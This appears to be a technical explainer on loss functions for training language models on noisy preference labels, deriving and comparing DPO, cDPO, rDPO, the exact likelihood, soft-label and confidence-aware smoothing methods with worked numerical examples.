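# Noise-robust loss functions for preference optimization

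## Preference labels, the DPO loss and the ways a label can be wrong

Preference optimization is a stage in training language models. A developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, a person or a model labels one answer in each pair as better, and training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers like the preferred ones. Some of the labels are wrong, and noise-robust loss functions are training objectives designed to limit the damage these errors do. How well they work depends on how the errors arise, and above all on whether the errors are random or share a cause and favor the same kind of answer.

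Each preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one labeled as preferred (or "chosen") and the other as rejected. In a minimal example from Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen answer is "blue" and the rejected one is "green". Most real pairs are harder to judge. In the usual recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the developer samples both answers from the model to be trained, asks human labelers which is better and stores their choices as a fixed dataset. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) note that labels can also come from reward models (networks trained to score answers) and AI agents. They explain that annotators are asked to compare answers instead of scoring them because controlled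 experiments suggest that people find comparisons less taxing than absolute ratings.

### From a label to a push on the model

Learning from comparisons requires an assumption about how quality produces labels. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer a hidden number, its reward r, and sets the chance that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

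The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Before 2023 developers typically used these labels in two steps. They fitted a reward model to the comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. The best possible model under that penalized objective has a known form: its probability for an answer equals the starting model's probability times e^(r/β), divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt. Solving for r expresses the reward through the two models' probabilities. Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward constant cancels. What remains is the margin:

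m = β × [ log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) ].

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy made before training, and β is a positive constant that sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from π_ref. A positive margin m means that training has shifted the model toward the answer labeled as preferred. The model assigns the label a probability of σ(m), and the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, −log σ(m).

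DPO takes little compute, and its use has spread. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) call it a standard objective for training on fixed preference data. Excitement about it is probably past its peak. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert compares the mood around DPO variants in 2024 to the mood around reinforcement learning in 2025 and tool use in 2026.

A gradient step on one pair raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected answer, with a strength of β times σ(−m). The factor σ(−m) is the gradient weight.

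| Margin m | Loss −log σ(m) | Gradient weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| +3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Rafailov and colleagues regard this weighting as a strength because it concentrates training on the pairs that the model still orders wrongly, and they report that training without it can make the model degenerate. This reasoning assumes that the labels are correct, but the weight is largest wherever the model disagrees with the label, even if the label is wrong. Suppose the model has learned from many correct pairs that accurate answers beat inaccurate ones, and it then meets a pair with a flipped label, one that names the inaccurate answer as preferred. If the margin on this pair is −3, its weight is 0.95, while a correct pair with a margin of +3 has a weight of 0.05. The exact ratio is e³, or about 20, so one flipped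 pair has as much weight as about twenty correct pairs that the model has already learned. The actual change to the model also depends on the text of the answers.

When training begins, the model is identical to its reference copy, so every margin is zero and flipped and correct pairs both have a weight of 0.50. A flipped pair gets a high weight only after the model has learned the opposite preference from the rest of the data. If many pairs contain the same error, the model learns the error, the margins on those pairs become positive, and their weights fall as if the labels were right.

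### Disagreement, ties and mistakes

The literature uses the word "noise" for several different problems. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies it to preference pairs that are "incorrect and ambiguous", which are two different problems. It helps to distinguish honest disagreement, forced ties and mistakes.

If seven people in ten prefer answer A and three prefer B, none of their labels is wrong. The Bradley-Terry model represents this split as a reward difference of about 0.85, which gives A a preference probability of 70%. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) explicitly treats each label as a Bernoulli variable, that is, one toss of a coin weighted by the true preference probability. If DPO trains on all ten labels, the gradients from the two groups cancel when 0.7 × σ(−m) = 0.3 × σ(m), where m is the margin in favor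 of A. This happens at m = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The three minority labels stop the margin from growing without limit, so a developer who deleted them as noise would get an overconfident model.

Trained models do not reproduce such splits very well. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several annotators per pair and found diverging preferences in over 30% of examples. They judged that factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced over 75% of the disagreements. One pair had answers of 356 and 53 words to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Bradley-Terry reward models trained on these datasets favored one answer about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label.

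Annotators can also disagree in a way that a single reward cannot represent. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives an example in which two annotators with different favorite temperatures compare coffees served at various temperatures, and the dataset does not record who gave which label. A model fitted as if one annotator gave all the labels matches neither person's preferences.

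A forced tie occurs when two answers are equally good, or too close to call, but the annotator has to pick a winner. Gao and colleagues note that annotators of text usually have no option to declare a tie. The resulting label is random, but it cannot be a flip, since neither answer is worse. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses an idea from the statisticians Rao and Kupper, who reasoned in 1967 that a judge has a threshold of perception and cannot express a real preference when the difference between two options falls below it. Annotators differ in how readily they call a tie. In the expert comparisons reported in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgment, some annotators never declared a tie and others did so up to 25.7% of the time.

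The ideal margin on a tied pair is zero, but a single forced label pushes the model away from zero, with no opposite label to balance it. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of tied pairs in machine translation. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two closest in score formed a tied pair. Plain DPO produced its best translations when trained on the clear pairs alone. Adding the tied pairs lowered quality and kept the model closer to its starting copy. Chen and colleagues note that the developers of the Llama 3 models discarded pairs with similar answers.

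A label can also be wrong because the labeler made a mistake, such as misreading the prompt, overlooking a false claim or clicking the wrong button. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for such mistakes and for errors caused by unclear guidelines, and treats disagreement that comes from personal beliefs and experience as signal. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because researchers need some standard for which answer is better before they can call a label a mistake. Gao and colleagues count a label as noisy if it differs from a reference judgment, such as a domain expert's. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) shows that the same label can count as correct or flipped depending on whose judgment is the reference. On 2,885 items where two experts agreed with each other and two crowdworkers agreed with each other, the experts and the crowdworkers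 chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

### Why one label per pair cannot tell them apart

Let p be the share of labelers who truly prefer A, and let ε be the flip rate, the probability that a label comes out reversed. The probability that the dataset records A as the winner is then

q = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p).

This is one equation with two unknowns. A value of q = 0.7 fits all of the following:

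- Tastes split seven to three and nobody slips (p = 0.7, ε = 0).
- Everyone prefers A, and 30% of the labels are slips (p = 1, ε = 0.3).
- Nine people in ten prefer A, and a quarter of the labels are slips (p = 0.9, ε = 0.25).
- Four people in ten clearly prefer A, and the other six see no difference and guess.

When each pair has only one label, even q can't be observed, because the dataset records either A or B. Jha notes that few preference datasets keep separate labels from several annotators.

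Collecting more labels helps under certain conditions. For ordinary classification, *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (2022) proves that three independent noisy labels per item are necessary and sufficient to recover error rates that vary from item to item. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) adds that the result assumes "informative" labels, meaning roughly that a labeler's choices must shift with the true class. The setting also assumes that each item has one true class that every labeler is trying to name, and there is no such class where people's preferences really differ. In that case, ten thousand labels would measure the 70% very precisely but still not show how much of it comes from taste and how much from slips. A developer who wants to separate the two needs other data, such as a tie option, a stated reason or a second verdict from the same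 person on another day.

### Models of how labels go wrong

Every robust loss relies on an assumption about how labeling errors occur, because the data cannot show this. The simplest assumption is random flips, where each label is reversed with the same probability ε, independently of the other labels and the content of the answers. For example, an annotator who accidentally reverses one label in twenty, regardless of the pair, produces random flips with ε = 0.05. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume that ε is below one half and apply the flips to labels that already follow the Bradley-Terry model, so their ε excludes honest disagreement. Gao and colleagues measure noise against the ordering of a reference reward model, so minority preferences also count as noise. If annotators' preferences split 70/30 on a pair and nobody reverses a label by accident, the flip rate is zero under the first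 definition and the noise rate is 30% under the second, which makes published noise levels hard to compare.

A slightly richer model has two flip rates that depend on the true label, which in preference data is whether the better answer comes first or second. For example, a hurried annotator who favors the first answer might mislabel 5% of pairs when the first answer is better and 30% when the second is. Language models used as judges have a similar weakness. The three that Jha tested reversed their verdicts on 23.7% to 44.6% of items when the answers were swapped. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, show that two such rates reduce to a single average rate. Position has no meaning of its own, since swapping the answers reverses the label and otherwise leaves the pair unchanged. If better answers are equally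 common in both positions, the hurried annotator's average rate is 17.5%.

The averaging works only if position is unrelated to content. Nishimori and colleagues illustrate their model with an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's, but this example fits the model poorly. If GPT-4's style is visible in the text, the annotator's errors depend on the text. The annotator's error rate is also 1 whenever GPT-4's answer is the worse one, while the theory assumes error rates below one half.

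When flips are content-dependent, the flip rate is a function of the prompt and the two answers. For example, an annotator may check short factual answers reliably but often err on long proofs. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) notes that such noise violates the most widely used assumption, which is that the noisy label is independent of the item once the true label is known. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) applies the idea to preference data and makes the probability of a flip depend on the content and on the relation between the two answers.

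A varying flip rate describes how often errors occur, but correlated errors also lean in the same direction because they share a cause. If annotators like long answers and pick the longer one even when it is worse, their errors all favor length, and adding annotators with the same preference does not help. If three labelers err independently on 20% of pairs, their majority is wrong on about 10%, but if they all err on the same 20%, it is wrong on 20%. Machine judges' errors can have unexpected shared causes. When Jha changed only the output format that a judge had to use, 146 of 500 verdicts moved from the first answer to the second and 3 moved the other way. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about how much detail they want, so whether a preference for length counts as a bias depends on whom the developer means to serve.

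Someone may deliberately reverse particular labels. *When Human Preferences Flip* mentions malicious alteration of annotations as one source of noise. A contractor might reverse every label on prompts about a competitor's product and no others, which would keep the overall flip rate low but concentrate the damage on those prompts.

A loss is robust to one of these noise models if, given enough data, minimizing it on noisy labels produces the same trained model as minimizing it on clean labels. Robustness depends on both the loss and the noise model, so a proof for random flips does not cover annotators who share a preference for long answers.

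## Theory: correcting for one known flip rate

Random flips are the easiest kind of noise to correct for, because a single number, the flip rate ε, describes them. Suppose the labels would follow the Bradley-Terry model without the flips, and the developer knows ε, which is below one half. If ε were exactly one half, the labels would be completely random, and a model could learn nothing from them with any loss function.

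Three losses follow from these assumptions. Each combines a term for the pair as labeled with a term for the same pair with the label reversed. The DPO loss at margin m is L(m) = −log σ(m). Reversing the label changes the sign of the margin, so the loss on the reversed pair is L(−m).

### The exact likelihood

The textbook way to fit a model to noisy data is to write down the probability of what the dataset records. A label that names A as the winner can arise in two ways. Either the labeler preferred A and the label survived, which has probability (1 − ε)σ(m) under the model, or the labeler preferred B and an accident reversed the label, which has probability εσ(−m). The loss is the negative logarithm of the sum:

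exact loss = −log[ (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m) ].

At ε = 0.2, the probability in the brackets lies between 0.2 and 0.8 for any margin. The loss on a label that contradicts the model is therefore at most −log 0.2, or about 1.61, while the DPO loss on such a label has no upper bound.

Differentiating gives the gradient weight:

weight = (1 − 2ε)σ(m)σ(−m) / [ (1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m) ].

This expression equals the probability that the label is genuine, by Bayes' rule, minus σ(m). Suppose ε = 0.2 and a pair has a margin of −3. Before the label arrives, the model gives a 5% chance that the labeler prefers the answer in question. If that answer is then labeled the winner, the chance rises to only 17%, because an accidental flip is still much more likely than a genuine preference. The weight is the difference, 0.12. At this ε, the weight peaks at one third, at a margin of about −0.7, and falls toward zero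 on both sides.

With unlimited data, the exact loss recovers the true preferences. It is lowest when the model correctly predicts how often the noisy labels name A, which happens when σ(m) equals p, the share of labelers who really prefer A.

### cDPO, or label smoothing

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues derive cDPO as an approximation to the exact loss. The logarithm is a concave function, and Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of a weighted average is at least as large as the weighted average of the logarithms. Moving the logarithm inside the brackets therefore gives an upper bound:

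exact loss ≤ (1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m).

The right-hand side is the cDPO loss. The two sides are equal at a margin of zero. At ε = 0.2 and a margin of −3, the exact loss is 1.48 and the cDPO loss is 2.45. At a margin of −10, the losses are 1.61 and 8.0, respectively. The approximation is poor on pairs whose labels strongly contradict the model, and flipped labels are concentrated in these pairs once the model has learned the right preference from other pairs.

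Ray Chowdhury and colleagues credit the loss to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, one of the creators of DPO, but the formula is older. Researchers have long trained classifiers with label smoothing, which sets the training target for the labeled class to, for example, 0.9 instead of 1. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton examined the practice in 2019. Wang and colleagues used the same formula in 2024 to train reward models.

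A small identity makes cDPO easier to understand. Since σ(−m) = σ(m) × e^(−m), the loss on the reversed pair is L(−m) = L(m) + m. Substituting this gives

cDPO loss = L(m) + εm.

cDPO is the DPO loss plus a penalty proportional to the margin. This loss is lowest at a margin of m = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 2.20 for ε = 0.1, 1.39 for ε = 0.2 and 0.41 for ε = 0.4. Above that point, the gradient weight is negative and training reduces the margin. The limit is looser than "conservative" suggests, because with β = 0.1, the default in Hugging Face's trainer, a margin of 1.39 means that the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's is about a million times what it was in the reference model.

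cDPO does not correct for random label flips because it changes the average loss in the same way they do. Let m be the margin in favor of the answer the labeler really preferred. If labels are flipped with probability ε, the DPO loss on noisy labels averages (1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m), which is the cDPO loss on clean labels. Applying cDPO to noisy labels smooths them a second time, increasing the average penalty added to L(m) from εm to 2ε(1 − ε)m.

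In the earlier example, 70% of many labelers prefer A, so the correct margin is 0.85. With ε = 0.2, plain DPO settles at 0.49 and cDPO at 0.29. If every labeler prefers A, DPO on clean labels would let the margin grow indefinitely. On noisy labels, DPO settles at 1.39 and cDPO at 0.75.

All of these margins have the right sign, so with random flips and enough labels for each comparison, even plain DPO picks the right winner and only gets the strength of the preference wrong. cDPO makes that error larger, so it isn't robust in the sense of producing the same model that clean labels would. Its benefit has to come from training on limited data, where it caps how far any single label, right or wrong, can push the model.

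### rDPO, an unbiased estimate of the clean loss

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose rDPO as a loss that matches the clean DPO loss on average. They begin with the log-odds of a preference, log(p/(1 − p)), which random flips pull toward zero. In the example above they fall from 0.85 to 0.49. To undo this, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues replace the model's probability with the score

σ(m)^(1 − ε) / σ(−m)^ε,

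which has the same log-odds as the clean probability. The score is not a probability itself, since it can exceed 1: at ε = 0.2 and m = 3 it is 1.77. Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by 1 − 2ε gives

rDPO loss = [ (1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε).

The proof that this loss is unbiased takes two lines. Let m again be the margin in favor of the labeler's real choice. With probability 1 − ε the label survives and the loss takes its value at m, and with probability ε it takes its value at −m. The average is

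[ (1 − ε)²L(m) − ε(1 − ε)L(−m) + ε(1 − ε)L(−m) − ε²L(m) ] / (1 − 2ε)
= [ (1 − ε)² − ε² ] L(m) / (1 − 2ε) = L(m).

The L(−m) terms cancel, and (1 − ε)² − ε² equals 1 − 2ε.

The identity from the previous subsection shows what the correction does:

rDPO loss = L(m) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)] × m.

rDPO adds a bonus on the margin m, whereas cDPO adds a penalty. At ε = 0.2 the bonus is one third of m. On a flipped pair it rewards the wrong answer, so flips reduce the average bonus to 0.2m, which exactly offsets the penalty that they cause in the DPO loss.

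The approach comes from research on ordinary classification. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues based their noise model partly on *Learning with Noisy Labels*, a 2013 paper on two-class problems by Natarajan, Dhillon, Ravikumar and Tewari. Natarajan also co-wrote the rDPO paper. The 2013 paper bounded how much worse a classifier trained on noisy labels would do on clean data. A language model's developer cares instead about the reward of the answers the model generates, and a bound on classification error doesn't directly give a bound on that reward.

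Ray Chowdhury and colleagues correctly point out that neither the exact likelihood nor cDPO matches the clean DPO loss on average. This bias matters much less for the exact likelihood. In cDPO it moves the minimum to the wrong margin, while the exact loss still has its minimum in the right place as long as the Bradley-Terry model holds and the language model is flexible enough to fit the true preferences.

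rDPO adds protection when those conditions fail. Its average equals the clean DPO loss at every setting of the model's parameters, so the two losses have the same minimum even if Bradley-Terry describes the labelers badly. The exact likelihood has no such guarantee, but standard statistical theory implies that when the model is correct, maximum likelihood is at least as precise as rDPO in large samples.

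### How hard each loss pushes

The gradient weights of cDPO and rDPO differ from DPO's by constants. The weight is σ(−m) − ε for cDPO and σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) for rDPO, where m is again the margin in favor of the answer labeled as preferred. The table compares all the losses at ε = 0.2.

| Margin m | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.29 | 0.12 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1.06 | 0.33 |
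| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| +1 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| +3 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.035 |

Of these losses, only the exact likelihood reduces a pair's weight according to how suspicious the pair is. cDPO subtracts the same amount from every pair's weight, so the pair that contradicts the model most still gets the highest weight. rDPO increases every weight, including those of flipped pairs. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO pushes harder than DPO in the wrong direction when a label is flipped, but argue that correct labels outnumber flips and also get more weight.

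A worked example shows how this balances out. Suppose 100 pairs all compare an accurate answer with an inaccurate one, every labeler prefers accuracy, and accidents have reversed 20 of the labels. The model has already reached a margin of 3 in favor of the accurate answer on every pair. With 100 clean labels, DPO's weights would add up to a push of 4.74 toward accuracy. With the noisy labels, the totals are as follows:

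- DPO gives a push of 15.3 away from accuracy, because the 20 flipped pairs outweigh the 80 correct ones.
- cDPO gives a push of 27.3 away from accuracy.
- rDPO gives 30.46 toward accuracy from the correct pairs and 25.72 against it from the flipped ones, which leaves 4.74, the same as with clean labels.
- The exact likelihood gives a push of 0.4 toward accuracy, in the right direction but very small.

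The cancellation in rDPO depends on the pairs sharing something that the model can learn. If the model can memorize each pair separately, nothing cancels. The rDPO loss on a single pair has no lower bound. At ε = 0.2, it is −0.95 at a margin of 3 and falls by at least 1/3 for each additional unit of margin. A model that memorizes can therefore keep lowering its training loss by increasing all 100 margins, including the 20 that favor the inaccurate answer.

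When several labelers judge the same comparison, the rDPO loss has a minimum only if the share of labels that agree is below 1 − ε, or 80% here. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so agreement is always 100% and the loss has no minimum. The margins then keep growing unless something other than the loss limits them, such as a short training run or a model that can't memorize the data.

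Memorizing a flipped pair does less harm under cDPO because the margin stops growing at 1.39, though the model still learns to prefer the wrong response. Under the exact likelihood, the margin on a memorized pair can keep growing, but the gradient that increases it shrinks.

A weakness of the exact likelihood is that it gives a correct label that contradicts a mistaken model the same small weight as a flipped label that contradicts a correct model. If the model has a margin of −3 on a correctly labeled pair, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.95, while the exact likelihood gives it 0.12. At the start of training, both losses weight flipped and correct labels equally, so the exact likelihood's protection against flips develops only if early training moves the model toward the correct labels.

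All of this assumes that the developer has the right ε. If the real flip rate is 0.1 and the developer sets ε to 0.2 in rDPO, the bonus is too large and the average loss becomes L(m) − 0.17m. On comparisons where all labelers agree, the margin then grows without limit, even with unlimited data. If the real rate is 0.2 and the setting is 0.1, the average loss is L(m) + 0.125m, and the only harm is that some shrinkage remains. Overestimating ε is therefore the riskier mistake. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues treat ε as known in their proofs and suggest tuning it by cross-validation in practice.

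### The error bound and the price of noise

The rDPO loss is unbiased, meaning that it equals the clean DPO loss when averaged over endless repetitions of the labeling. But a developer has only one dataset, and the loss on any one label can be far from that average. At ε = 0.2 and a true margin of 3, the clean DPO loss is 0.05, while the rDPO loss is −0.95 if the label is correct and 4.05 if it is flipped. The rDPO loss averages 0.05, with a standard deviation of 2. At ε = 0.4 the standard deviation is 7.3. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the variance stays below a constant, but only for the loss before it is divided by 1 − 2ε, which leaves out most of the growth in variance as ε rises.

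Their main theorem turns this scatter into a bound on the error of the trained model. If d is the number of trained parameters and n the number of pairs, the distance between the learned parameters and the ideal ones is, with high probability, at most of order

[1/(1 − 2ε)] × √(d/n).

A second theorem extends the bound to the gap in average reward between the trained model and the best possible one, the quantity the developer cares about. Setting ε = 0 gives a bound for plain DPO on clean labels, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues believe was the first such bound.

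A flip rate of ε multiplies the error by 1/(1 − 2ε). Because the error falls with the square root of the number of pairs, offsetting this factor takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 0.1, 2.8 at 0.2, 6.25 at 0.3 and 25 at 0.4. At a flip rate of 0.4, 10,000 noisy pairs give the same error as about 400 clean ones.

These figures compare two upper bounds, so they don't measure how much noise hurts in practice. Still, changing the loss function could not remove the harm entirely, because noisy labels contain less Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an observation narrows down an estimate. When two answers are equally good, a noisy label contains (1 − 2ε)² times as much information as a clean one, which is the same factor as in the comparison of bounds. Noise removes a larger share of the information when one answer is clearly better.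 At a true margin of 3 and ε = 0.2, it takes about 11 noisy labels to estimate the margin as precisely as one clean label does.

The theorem rests on several assumptions besides a known ε and Bradley-Terry labels:

- The policy (the language model viewed as a rule for choosing answers) is log-linear. Apart from a normalizing constant, the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues compare this to freezing a language model and training its last layer.
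- The features, weights and rewards all have a maximum size. This rules out the runaway margins described above.
- The starting model has good feature coverage, meaning that its answers vary along every feature. If none of its answers ever contained a joke, for example, the comparisons couldn't show how much people like jokes.

The first assumption is the hardest to accept for language models, since developers usually train far more than the last layer. The parameter bound has a version for general neural networks, but it contains an extra term that stays above zero no matter how many pairs the developer collects. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the error disappears with more data for the models people train with rDPO.

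The order-of-magnitude notation also hides a large constant. The full bound includes a factor 1/γ, where γ is the slope of the sigmoid at the largest margin the model is allowed to reach. This factor is about 22 if margins can go up to 3 and about 22,000 if they can go up to 10, and the required number of pairs depends on its square. The theorem shows how the effect of noise grows with ε, but a developer can't use it to calculate how many pairs to buy.

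It also describes the model that minimizes the loss, but real training stops after a limited number of steps, often well before the minimum. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li analyze training with a limited number of steps for a family of losses that includes DPO, and describe how performance on new data declines as the noise rate rises.

### Beyond DPO and Bradley-Terry

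The unbiasedness proof holds for any formula for L because it uses only the loss for the pair as labeled and the loss for the reversed pair. The same correction can therefore be used to train a separate reward model. The developer replaces m with the difference between the two predicted rewards, trains the reward model with the corrected loss and then runs reinforcement learning as usual. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues call this procedure rPPO, after PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

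They also apply the correction to the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), which SLiC uses and which is zero once the margin exceeds 1. The corrected version keeps falling beyond that point, by a third of a unit per unit of margin at ε = 0.2, just as rDPO does. Squared losses behave better because they still have a minimum after the correction. For IPO, which penalizes the squared distance between the margin and a target of 0.5, the correction amounts to raising the target to 0.5/(1 − 2ε), or 0.83 at ε = 0.2.

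The error bounds also hold when Bradley-Terry is replaced by the probit model, which uses the cumulative normal distribution instead of the sigmoid. The correction also extends to rankings of more than two answers. For these rankings, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume that with probability ε, noise replaces the true ranking with another one, chosen uniformly at random. This assumption is mathematically convenient but implausible, because a tired annotator who ranks four answers is more likely to swap two neighbors than to reverse the whole list. The correction also requires computing the loss for all 24 orderings of the four answers.

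### Which formula is which

cDPO and rDPO are easy to confuse, since their names are similar, they use the same ε and their formulas differ mainly in a sign. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, which introduces a method called γ-PO, print (1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m) as the rDPO loss and cite Ray Chowdhury and colleagues for it. This is the cDPO formula. Their theorem relating γ-PO to "rDPO" is accordingly about label smoothing, and anyone who uses the rDPO results in their tables should first check which loss produced them. The same tables include R-DPO, a length-regularized method that has nothing to do with flip rates.

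The two losses are also easy to confuse in software. In version 0.9.4 of TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, the argument `label_smoothing` set the flip rate for both. The default loss type produced cDPO and `loss_type="robust"` produced rDPO, so a developer who changed only the loss type replaced a penalty on the margin with a bonus. More recent TRL documentation describes the argument only for rDPO and an unrelated loss called EXO, and no longer lists cDPO. In torchtune, a training library from PyTorch, an argument with the same name gives cDPO.

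The logged training loss can help distinguish cDPO from rDPO. At ε = 0.2, the cDPO loss can't fall below 0.50 on any pair, while the rDPO loss turns negative once the margin passes about 1.

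## Theory: soft labels and target margins

cDPO and rDPO apply one flip rate to the whole dataset, so they treat a pair on which ten people agreed like a pair that split them seven to three. Other losses give each pair its own degree of preference. The degree can be a target probability (a soft label) or an amount by which the preferred answer should win (a target margin). It can come from votes, ratings, a reward model or the model in training, and each of these sources makes its own errors.

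### A target probability for each pair

Let q be the target probability that answer A is the better one, and let m be the margin in favor of A. The soft-label version of the DPO loss is the cross-entropy

soft-label loss = qL(m) + (1 − q)L(−m).

Its slope in m is σ(m) − q. The loss falls as long as σ(m) is below q and rises afterwards, so the minimum is at σ(m) = q, which gives

m = log(q/(1 − q)).

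If seven of ten labelers prefer A, q is 0.7 and the margin settles at 0.85; if nine do, it settles at 2.20. If all ten do, the denominator is zero and the margin grows without limit, as it does under plain DPO. cDPO is the special case where q is 1 − ε for every labeled winner. At ε = 0.2 its target is 1.39, which is too high for the seven-to-three pair and too low for a pair on which everyone would agree.

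For a 7–3 vote, plain DPO trained on the ten separate labels reaches the same margin as DPO trained on the soft label, 0.85, because the average loss is the same. Soft labels help when the alternative is to store only the majority choice, which treats the vote as 10–0. They don't correct for flipped labels, and a flip rate of 0.2 lowers the margin to 0.49 with either method.

Votes among few labelers also exaggerate agreement. If 80% of people prefer A, three labelers all choose A about half the time, and a single labeler's vote is always unanimous. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar et al., 2024) uses this case to explain why DPO overfits. A true preference of 0.8 can easily look like 1 in a small sample, and the best policy under DPO then never produces the losing answer, whatever the value of β. A standard statistical remedy is to add one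 imaginary vote to each side. A 10–0 vote becomes 11–1, with a target margin of 2.40, and a single label becomes 2–1, with a target margin of 0.69.

Furuta and colleagues proposed another use of soft labels in 2024, based on geometric averages of likelihoods. In the DPO formula, π(A)^q × π(B)^(1 − q) replaces the probability of A, and the same product with the exponents swapped replaces the probability of B. The reference probabilities change in the same way. After taking logarithms, this multiplies the margin by 2q − 1, so the loss is L((2q − 1)m). A tied pair, with q = 0.5, has no effect on training. At q = 0.7 and a margin of zero, the gradient weight is 0.20, the same as for the cross-entropy. At a margin of 0.85, the cross-entropy weight falls to zero, but the geometric loss still has a weight of 0.17. Its weight never reaches zero, so the loss slows training on doubtful pairs but doesn't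 limit how large their margins can grow.

Both losses assume that the soft labels are calibrated, meaning that among pairs with a soft label of 0.7, people prefer A 70% of the time. If the source assigns 0.95 to pairs where people prefer A 70% of the time, the cross-entropy trains toward a margin of 2.94 instead of 0.85. When the labels come from votes, labelers who share a bias can also unanimously choose the wrong answer.

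### Smoothing by confidence

With only one label per pair, a developer has to estimate the degree of preference without votes. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) starts from the cDPO formula and works out how much to smooth each label. Without smoothing, the gradient from one label is right on average but varies a lot, because the label may come from the majority or the minority. With smoothing of 0.5, both possible labels give the same gradient, so the variance is zero but the label has no effect. If p is the true preference probability, the expected squared error is smallest at a smoothing of 2p(1 − p). This is 0 for unanimous preferences, 0.18 at p = 0.9 and 0.42 at p = 0.7.

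They also derive a rule that maximizes the chance of getting the ideal gradient exactly. The rule sets the smoothing to the minority share, which is 0.3 at p = 0.7. The 70% of labels that match the majority then become targets of 0.7, the correct value. Huang and colleagues compared the rules in simulated logistic regressions with few examples per parameter, supplying the true p to both. The minority-share rule had the lowest average test loss, ahead of the squared-error rule and no smoothing.

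In real training, p is unknown. Huang and colleagues therefore propose Confidence Aware Label Smoothing, which groups pairs by how confident the model being trained is about the winner. Each group's smoothing is the share of its labels that contradict the model. Suppose the model gives the response it favors a probability between 80% and 90% on 1,000 pairs, and the labels contradict it on 250 of them. Every label in the group then gets a target of 0.75. This adds almost no computation, since training already computes the model's probabilities.

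The method handles ambiguous pairs better than mistaken labels, because it smooths a label that contradicts a confident model as much as one that agrees with it. If the model is 95% sure on a group of pairs and 5% of the labels disagree with it, those suspect labels get a target of 0.95 and a gradient weight of 0.90, compared with a weight of 0.75 under cDPO with ε = 0.2.

Smoothing also introduces bias. At a true preference of 0.7, the model converges to 0.58, with a margin of 0.32 instead of 0.85. Huang and colleagues note that their theorem is hard to extend to larger batches. This matters because averaging over many labels reduces the variance that smoothing was supposed to control, but not the bias. They also acknowledge that the method relies on accurate confidence estimates. If the labels share an error that the model has already learned, they match its predictions, and the method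 smooths those pairs less.

### Targets from a reward model

A reward model can estimate the degree of preference from one label per pair because it generalizes across pairs. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, first show how DPO can fail without one. If no answer appears in two pairs and the model can set every answer's probability freely, the DPO optimum has infinite margins for any β. An optimal model can also put nearly all its probability on answers that never appeared in the data, because the loss reaches its minimum once the rejected answers have zero probability, provided the chosen ones keep some probability, however small.

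Their alternative is to train a reward model on the preference data and then train the language model with

distillation loss = [ r(A) − r(B) − m ]².

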